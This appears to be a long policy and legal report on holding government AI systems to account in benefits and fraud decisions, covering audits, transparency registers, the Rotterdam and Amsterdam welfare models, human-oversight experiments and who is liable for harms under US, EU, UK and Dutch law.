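Two audits of tax agencies found gaps in risk assessment. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a September 2026 watchdog report on the US Internal Revenue Service, which was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office judged the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective, and found that about three-quarters of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment.

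If an assessment is missing, no official has knowingly accepted the model's risks. Auditors can establish this from the files without testing the model, but a missing assessment does not mean that the model is harming anyone.

### When agencies withhold records

Auditors can do little if an agency refuses to hand over its files. In 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), placed teams inside federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office spent 18 months trying to establish what data six of these teams could see and whether the agencies had kept it secure. The audit concerned access to data rather than AI, but auditors would need the same kinds of records to find out who could alter a fraud model or read the claims it scores.

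Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that four agencies gave GAO partial information. This information showed that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO could not determine how much the teams could see or do in them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information about access.

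The agencies that replied gave several reasons for withholding records. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau added that GAO's requests were unduly burdensome and that GAO poorly understood how the executive branch manages staff. In all, two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

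NOAA's argument has some basis in the law, which requires GAO to evaluate programmes when a committee asks, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the same law lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, so it is hard to see why it matters who suggested this one. The concern about sensitive information is more reasonable in principle. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such material from these and other agencies, that it kept the material as confidential as the agencies themselves must, and that none of the agencies' reasons reduced its legal right to see it.

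GAO can sue for records but almost never does. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney over the records of his energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of GAO lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal. In the DOGE audit, it published an account of what the agencies had withheld. The Democrats who had requested the audit could object, as Senator Gary Peters did, but as the minority they did not control the committees' power to subpoena documents. An auditor's right of access may therefore depend on whether the legislative majority is willing to defend it against a president of its own party.

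### Inspectors general and private auditors

Each large US federal agency has an inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct from inside the agency and reports to its head and to Congress. An inspector general's staff know the agency well and can follow one system for years. They can also subpoena documents from outside companies, which could help when a supplier keeps its test results private.

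The independence of inspectors general is less secure than GAO's. The president can remove the inspectors general of the main departments but cannot dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

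An agency or a supplier can also hire a private firm to audit a system. The firm may have specialists that a public audit office can't afford, and it can test the system before launch, when changes are cheapest. But as with a review by the agency's own staff, the people being checked may choose who checks them. The client also usually decides what the firm examines and whether anyone else sees the results, and a firm that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

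Private auditors also lack agreed standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says there is no consensus on how to perform an audit, so quality can vary widely, and auditors may face legal claims if they give false assurance. One firm might calculate error rates for every group of claimants while another reads the supplier's documentation and reports no problems. A public audit office can avoid many of these problems by hiring the specialists itself, deciding what they test and publishing what they find.

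## What can the public see and challenge?

An audit office is unlikely to look into one family's suspended payment, so the family in the benefits example has to bring its own challenge. It needs a notice that the payment has stopped, the reasons, and somewhere to appeal. A letter explaining the score of 91 would help the family, but other voters would learn little from it. Citizens who have never claimed a benefit need to know which systems their government runs and whether they work. A web page describing the fraud model would inform them, but the family still wouldn't find out from it that a job was counted twice.

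### Technological due process

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before cutting off their benefits. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining such protections. Some states' benefits software kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so officials could not properly explain it to claimants. Programmers also changed the rules when they turned them into code. Colorado's system asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, and may have applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients.

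Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail recording each rule it applied, the facts it relied on and who entered them. Officials hearing appeals would receive training on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence should outweigh it. They would also have to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer. For the wider public, she wanted suppliers to publish their source code, agencies to test the software on scenarios written by independent experts, and review boards to let citizens comment on the design.

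US courts weigh the cost of extra safeguards like these against their likely benefit. Paying an expert to examine the software looks too expensive if only one child's medical cover is at stake. Citron argued that courts should also count the errors the examination might prevent in thousands of other cases.

Under her scheme, the family would receive a record showing both jobs and the dates listed for them in the feed. But a claimant cannot enforce these proposals unless a court or legislature adopts them. They also suit rule-based software better than machine learning. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to turn inputs into a score, so an audit trail can record the inputs and the score but cannot list the rules connecting them.

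The rules for recording AI use are still unsettled in the US federal government. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). A claimant's lawyer may therefore find no record to request. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

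### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people enforceable rights. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. The regulation's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise.

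Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, an automated decision is unlawful unless an exception permits it. If one does, the family can give its side, contest the result and have a person reconsider the decision. Under Article 15 it can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 law dropped the general prohibition for most kinds of data while keeping the right to human review.

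The agency's obvious defence is that a caseworker suspended the payment, so the decision was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how she had been scored, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

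The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Any other reading would have left applicants without an explanation, because the bank could not explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to, since the bank made the decision. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

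After SCHUFA, an agency cannot escape Article 22 just by putting a caseworker's name on the letter. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The family would similarly need to show that caseworkers nearly always suspend a payment when the score is above 80, and the agency holds the figures that would show this. Article 22 less clearly applies when a high score leads only to a closer look at the file.

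### What counts as an explanation

The next question was how much a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, explains that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead say how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court,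 which decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This kind of explanation would be very useful to the family. If the agency had to say that the score would have been below 80 with only one current job on file, the mother would spot the mistake at once, without needing the source code or any statistics. The ruling would help her less if the model were wrong about people like her in general, since she cannot see anyone else's results.

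The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an official uses a high-risk system's output to make a significant decision, so the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. This right will probably have little effect until the Act's postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

People also need to know that an automated system was involved before they can ask about it. The Dutch parliament wanted agencies to tell citizens whenever automated risk selection had contributed to a decision about them, and to explain how to object. In July 2026, the Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) instead promised general information by the end of the year, through the public algorithm register and agencies' privacy statements. It postponed a decision on individual letters until a study was finished. A Dutch family could therefore find a description of the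 fraud model online without learning that it had selected them.

### The British and Dutch registers

Britain's register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Each record names the public body responsible and any supplier, explains what the tool does and why the body uses it, and describes the data, the role of staff, the main risks and how to appeal. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. This includes scoring tools whose results an official reviews, as well as pilots, which the US rules largely exempt. Local councils and police forces are encouraged but not required to take part.

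Making the standard compulsory led public bodies to publish many more records. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, by the outside research group Tesseract, counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, had six.

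Departments met their target by publishing records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target left out anything they had found or bought since, as well as the many public bodies attached to departments. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* therefore overstates what the records cover when it describes them as giving "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services.

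The Dutch register is larger and also covers local government. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament in September that the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of the year. It declined to make registration a legal duty for the time being, but asked its internal auditors to check whether the entries were complete and accurate. Ministries had agreed to register high-risk AI by the end of 2025 and risk-selection tools by the end of 2026.

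Progress has varied between agencies. According to a letter from the Dutch government, in 2025 the customs service had published all 48 of the algorithms it considered to have a significant impact. The tax authority had 84 and had published 35 entries. The separate benefits service, which now handles the childcare allowance at the centre of the scandal, was not due to finish until 2026.

Both governments let agencies withhold details that could help people cheat. The British policy also protects national security and commercial secrets, though it warns agencies not to use the commercial exemption too freely. Agencies should usually describe a sensitive feature in general terms and keep the rest of the record. They leave out the whole record only if the tool's existence is secret.

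There is little evidence about who reads these registers. The Dutch government said in its September letter that regulators, researchers and other public bodies increasingly use a register meant mainly for citizens, but it gave no figures. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated in March 2026 whether British records improve public understanding and trust, but its summary includes no results. In an earlier study, CDEI's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, British participants thought that for higher-risk uses people should get the information before or when they encounter the algorithm. A claimant is much more likely to read a paragraph about the algorithm in the letter suspending her benefit than to search a government repository.

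Publishing a statement can also become a formality. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements on how they use AI, but a year later many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

Journalists learned far more about one Dutch model by obtaining the model itself. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the model and its training data and published its findings with *WIRED* in 2023.

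The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family situation, ability in Dutch and caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters tested it on invented profiles, changing one detail at a time. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each move a person up the ranking. The reporters also found that the model was poor at predicting who had broken the rules.

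These tests showed how the model treated different kinds of people, but not how many real investigations would have gone differently without it. They also came too late to protect anyone, because Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, the year its municipal audit office warned that the model could produce biased results.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's problems and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to help decide which new welfare applications to investigate. It used only 15 characteristics, excluding sex, age and nationality, and people could trace how it produced its scores. The city consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it on anyone.

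The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, even though it did not use nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap shrank.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Members opposed the project and questioned whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all, an objection that changing the training data could not resolve. The council could not veto the plan, and the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

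Over about three months, Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for an outside consultancy. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a detailed account in June 2025, after the city gave them access to the system.

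A pilot this size leaves only small groups to compare, so the new bias may have been partly due to chance. The model's failure to outperform caseworkers was reason enough to stop, because the project was meant to improve on them. The Participation Council, which spoke for the people the model would score, was right to doubt it. The city heard the council's objections but overruled them, and its later decision to stop seems to have been based on the pilot's results. Citron's proposed review boards could also be overruled, since she suggested that they comment on a system's design and testing but didn't specify any power to block it.

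### Would openness help people cheat?

Agencies worry that fraudsters will study a published model and adjust their claims. This is a reasonable concern if the model relies on something a claimant can easily misreport, such as household size. The concern is weaker for age or nationality, which are hard to fake. It is weaker still for error rates, because knowing that six out of seven flags are wrong would not help anyone commit fraud.

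Agencies can stretch this argument. In 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis of a model that looked for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. The analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department blacked out which groups the model flagged too often, saying this could help people game the system. Claimants therefore learned that the model treated some of them worse, but not which ones. A regulator or court could see the details in private, as the CJEU requires for trade secrets.

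A court in The Hague rejected a similar argument for secrecy in 2020. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and flag possible fraud. It refused to publish the system's risk model because people might change their behaviour. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person, which would have been very hard without seeing the model.

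### Who has the energy to appeal?

A right of appeal is less useful to people who are ill, in debt or about to lose their homes. Even a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it, as happened under Robodebt. If only the most persistent claimants appeal, an agency may mistake a low number of appeals for proof that its model works.

Agencies can reduce this burden by continuing payments until a person has checked the facts. Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and Article 22 helps because it is a prohibition, so families don't each have to assert a right. Groups can also sue on behalf of many people. In Idaho, a formula cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and the state called the formula a trade secret. The adults' lawyers obtained it through a federal lawsuit and discovered that officials had thrown out much of the underlying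 data because of errors. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula violated due process and ordered the state to fix it. The ruling covered about 4,000 people, most of whom could not have afforded their own expert.

The Idaho case is good evidence that disclosure can change a decision, although the formula was simple compared with a modern AI model. The lawyers had the formula, an expert who could test it and a judge who could order a remedy. Registers provide none of these. Neither the Dutch government's September letter nor the Government Digital Service's progress page mentions any system that an agency changed because someone read its entry. A lawyer or journalist can still use a register to find out which model to ask for.

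## Does human approval settle who is responsible?

If the family in the benefits example complains about its suspended payment, the agency will probably reply that a caseworker made the decision and the model only advised her. The Office of Personnel Management made much the same argument about hiring tools, and SCHUFA made it about credit scores. The argument is attractive because a caseworker, unlike a model, can answer for the decision, but it is sound only if she had a real chance to decide differently.

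### What the caseworker would need

She would need time to open the file. She would also need information beyond the score, such as payslips and the dates of each job, and the skill to notice that the two jobs can't both be current. Finally, she would need the authority to reject the score and some confidence that rejecting it would not count against her.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions. It lists assumptions that agencies wrongly make, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and that explanations help them. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act don't specify how much time reviewers should get for each file.

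### Do officials follow bad advice?

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's advice. They showed people a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly and evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

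The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it matches a stereotype. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

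The finding on automation bias is limited because it compares deference to AI with deference to a human expert. A caseworker who defers too easily to both would show no automation bias by this measure, but would still suspend the family's payment.

Police officers seem to be selective in a different way. *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment that gave Dutch officers a mock predictive policing system, found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers will reject some bad advice, but may also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice.

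A larger experiment tested whether professionals would resist an AI system they knew might discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either model. They were not public officials, but a benefits agency has little reason to assume its caseworkers would do better.

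### Experiments with language models

A chatbot's fluent sentences may make its errors harder to spot than an odd-looking score would. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this on 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

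The caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own. A chatbot that was at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, and one that was only 53% to 73% accurate raised it by 8. These overall gains don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The table covers 35 questions on which language models had produced wrong answers.

| Difficulty | Caseworkers alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
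|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most harm on questions that caseworkers could usually answer without help, though the exact size of the harm is uncertain because only four questions were that easy. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They also missed good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when their chatbot was perfect.

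*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers on 200 old cases, using the model in some weeks and not in others. Senior colleagues compared the drafts without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The model made no significant difference to average quality and saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance. All eight officials nevertheless rated it useful.

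These two studies conflict less than they seem. The Los Angeles caseworkers cover many programmes and were answering questions at the limits of their knowledge, while the Colorado officials were doing their ordinary job and edited the model's output. Results also depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found clear benefits when public employees used AI to search complex documents, but a weaker case for using it to analyse data.

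Officials who draft policy advice with a chatbot may also see only one of the answers it could have given. AlgorithmWatch found that changing the name of the minister in a prompt sometimes reversed the position the chatbot presented as following the best available evidence. An official who reads one answer carefully will not notice this. Her superiors may not know that she used a chatbot, since public employees have mostly adopted these tools individually, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). The same survey found that frontline staff use them at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules.

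### One officer and 575 claims

The fraud model in the audit example flagged 575 claims, of which 495 were honest. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, enough to open the file, compare the data feed with the payslips and perhaps phone an employer. Checking all 575 would take about 192 hours. An officer who reviews claims for six hours a day would need 32 working days, or more than six weeks.

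If her manager gives her five days, she has 1,800 minutes, or just over three minutes for each claim. She could read the score and skim a summary in that time, but she probably couldn't find a payslip. Or she could check 90 claims properly and approve the other 485 suspensions unread. If she picked the 90 at random, she would expect to clear about 77 honest claimants, and roughly 418 other honest claimants would lose their payments with her name on the letter. The caseworker with forty files a day has slightly more time, at nine minutes each.

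She also has reasons to accept the score when she is unsure. Accepting it may take one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a justification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

The agency could assign seven officers to the review for those five days, or raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer people. It could also keep paying everyone until someone has checked their claim. Each option would cost money or let some wrongful claims through. A full review would take about 2.4 hours for each of the 80 wrongful claims it could confirm. That may be well worth it, but the agency should subtract the cost from the savings it expects from the model. Whoever allowed only five days for the review determined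 how much scrutiny the claims would get, however conscientious the officer is.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers sometimes catch a model's mistakes in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling the software could require a supervisor's approval.

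These staff had information besides the score, because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records. The family's caseworker would be in a similar position if she could see the payslips. Some judgements also depend on professional knowledge that software handles badly. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace the themes of a case over time but could not reliably pick out which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially as cases became more complex.

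Earlier research reviewed in the Allegheny study suggests that people rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they have to justify their decisions to others. The Colorado trial offers some support for the point about time. Officials in the trial wrote questions without the model and without a backlog, and reviewers compared these with the questions the state had originally sent. The reviewers preferred the new questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. But the officials may also have been better than average, or have tried harder because they knew they were in a trial.

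Better design can also help people catch AI errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI assistance for people reporting illegal online content. One recommended an answer and explained it. The other, called evaluative AI, set out evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose the correct legal provision 28 percentage points more often. A benefits agency could do something similar by showing the caseworker the conflicting job dates before the score. It could also slip test files with known errors into her queue, as Gosciak and colleagues did with wrong suggestions, and measure how many she catches.

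### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Few governments ask for that kind of evidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that they all rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people do badly. Police in London, for example, greatly overestimated how often a live facial recognition system was right. When US judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores.

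Green also argues that these policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion. Green thinks the court was right to worry but chose a remedy that does not work. He argues that if officials would trust a system only with frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

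Green doesn't want the software to decide without reviewers. He would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could not use the system until this justification had gone through public review and won democratic approval. The approval stage seems the weaker part, since legislators may understand the system no better than the caseworker does. Requiring evidence about the reviewers seems easier to defend, and an agency could gather it in a pilot.

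The critique also goes too far if it compares reviewers with a perfect process. Officials made many mistakes before they had AI. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect. A model with a mediocre reviewer might improve on that, but an agency would have to measure error rates with and without the model to know.

### The moral crumple zone

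A reviewer who catches few errors may still take the blame for those they miss. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person, who may have had little control. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for the plane while software does most of the flying.

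The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the safety driver of an Uber test car, which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, and the company had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

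Similarly, the caseworker signed the suspension, so she owes the family her reasons. If she had 20 minutes and the payslips but approved the suspension without looking at them, she deserves some of the blame. If she had three minutes and her manager discouraged overrides, most of the blame belongs to the people who set her workload and launched the model without testing the data feed, even though she signed.

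A forum can investigate this without guessing what she was thinking. The agency's records may show how many files she received each day and how long she kept each one open. The committee could also ask what happened to caseworkers who overruled a score.

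## Who is liable when an AI recommendation causes harm?

Knowing who deserves blame for a decision does not settle who must pay for the damage. Suppose a woman with a spinal injury receives a disability payment of $1,400 a month. The agency's AI system reviews her file, overlooks a recent medical report and recommends ending the payment, and an official approves. The woman is in hospital when the notice arrives, so she misses the deadline to keep her payments during an appeal. She wins her appeal ten months later, but by then her mortgage lender has taken her home. She has lost $14,000 in payments, $50,000 she had put into the house, and $6,000 in moving and temporary housing costs.

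She could try to recover this money from the agency, the official or the company that supplied the AI. In the United States she would probably get the $14,000 but might well get none of the other $56,000.

### Back payments without compensation

An appeal is the simplest route. A tribunal can read the overlooked report, reverse the decision and order the agency to pay the arrears, without having to find out why the AI went wrong. But it normally decides only what she is owed under benefit law, which does not include the value of a house.

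In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered very similar losses, though no AI was involved. In the early 1980s the federal government reviewed disability claims in bulk, and about 200,000 people wrongly lost benefits that officials later restored. James Chilicky was recovering from open-heart surgery when he was told that his heart condition no longer disabled him. After he and two other claimants got most or all of their benefits back, they sued the officials behind the reviews for emotional distress and for the loss of food, shelter and other necessities.

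The court refused them damages by six votes to three. Congress had created an elaborate appeals system and reformed it twice after hearing about the hardship, but had never added compensation. The majority thought judges should not add it either, though it accepted that late benefits had not fully made up for the harm. A later decision, *Egbert v. Boule*, ended almost all damages claims brought directly under the US Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

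An agency that owes only back payments has little financial reason to avoid mistakes. If the woman wins, it pays the $14,000 it already owed her plus the cost of the appeal, but it keeps the money if she never appeals. In the first year of the 1980s reviews, half the people who lost their benefits appealed, and two-thirds of those got them back. Many of the people who didn't appeal may also have had valid claims.

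### Can she sue the agency?

The usual claim for a careless mistake is negligence. The person harmed would have to show that the agency owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused their loss. In the United States, they would also have to overcome sovereign immunity, the government's protection from lawsuits it has not agreed to. The federal government has agreed to many negligence suits under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the act excludes claims about a "discretionary function".

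Courts apply this exception in two steps. They first ask whether the official had a choice, or whether a statute, regulation or policy dictated what to do. If there was a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that could involve weighing social, economic or political considerations. Buying the AI and deciding how much staff time to spend checking it would probably meet both conditions, so the government would be immune even if it chose badly. The exception would not cover skipping a test that a binding rule required, because the official had no choice.

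The woman could argue that M-25-21 left the agency no choice about testing a high-impact system, though a court might not agree. If she receives federal Social Security, she may never be able to argue this, because the Social Security Act separately bars such suits over benefit claims.

English law reaches a similar result without relying on immunity. In the 1980s case *Jones v Department of Employment*, judges held that an official deciding an unemployment claim owed the claimant no duty of care, because Parliament had provided an appeal. Under Dutch law, by contrast, an authority is normally liable without further proof of carelessness when a court annuls its decision. But if the harm comes from paying money late, the authority usually owes only statutory interest. At 6% a year, that would be less than $400 in this example.

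In EU countries, the woman may have a stronger claim under data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss as well as distress, but she would have to show that the agency broke the regulation, not just that its decision was wrong, and that the breach caused her loss.

### Suing a US state

US states run many welfare programmes, and the Constitution protects the states from most claims for money in federal court. Federal judges can still order state officials to obey the law in future, so the outcome of a case may depend on whether the violation is continuing.

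In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Gillian Filyaw, who had lost her Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes. She argued that Nebraska's notice had violated her constitutional right to fair procedure, known as due process. The court held that the state's immunity protected the officials because she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. In 2022 the same court had let a case go ahead in Arkansas, where the state reassessed claimants every year and had no plans to change its assessment tool or notices, according to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*. Someone still subject to a system may therefore have a better case than someone it harmed only in the past.

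Cities and counties do not share the states' immunity. If a county ran the disability programme and its own policy violated the Constitution, the woman could seek damages from the county.

Some state courts also allow damages under their state constitutions. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) arose from MiDAS, the automated fraud-detection system. The agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 and seized his tax refund. It later admitted that he owed nothing and returned what it had taken. He sued for damages anyway, arguing that the agency had taken his property without proper notice or a hearing.

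The court ruled for him by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages over violations of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. An adequate remedy must protect the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The ordinary unemployment appeals process did not meet this test, because the claimants were challenging how MiDAS had taken their property, not asking for a fresh decision on their benefits. Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, a guide to the state's law, adds that governmental immunity is no defence to these claims.

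The court in *Chilicky* left compensation to Congress partly because an appeals system existed, whereas the Michigan court asked whether the appeals system was good enough. The dissenters objected that only the legislature may create new claims for damages, and that the majority's test gives lawmakers no guidance. Their concern about guidance is reasonable, since a legislature cannot easily predict which remedies a court will consider adequate. But under their approach, a state could violate the right and owe no compensation unless its own legislature chose to provide it.

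*Bauserman* would help the disabled woman only in some circumstances. It applies Michigan's constitution, which does not bind federal agencies. She would also have to sue quickly. Karl Williams, one of the original claimants, lost his case because he sued more than six months after the agency took his money. Due process also protects her against unfair procedure more than against wrong decisions. If the agency warned her properly, gave her a fair chance to respond and then misread the report, she might have no constitutional claim.

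### Could the official have to pay?

In US law, suing an official "in his official capacity" is in effect suing the agency, according to a guide from the US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas. To seek the official's own money, a person harmed by an AI recommendation would have to sue him as an individual. He could then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. An official who approved a plausible recommendation would probably be immune, because no court has clearly established how carefully he must check an AI's work.

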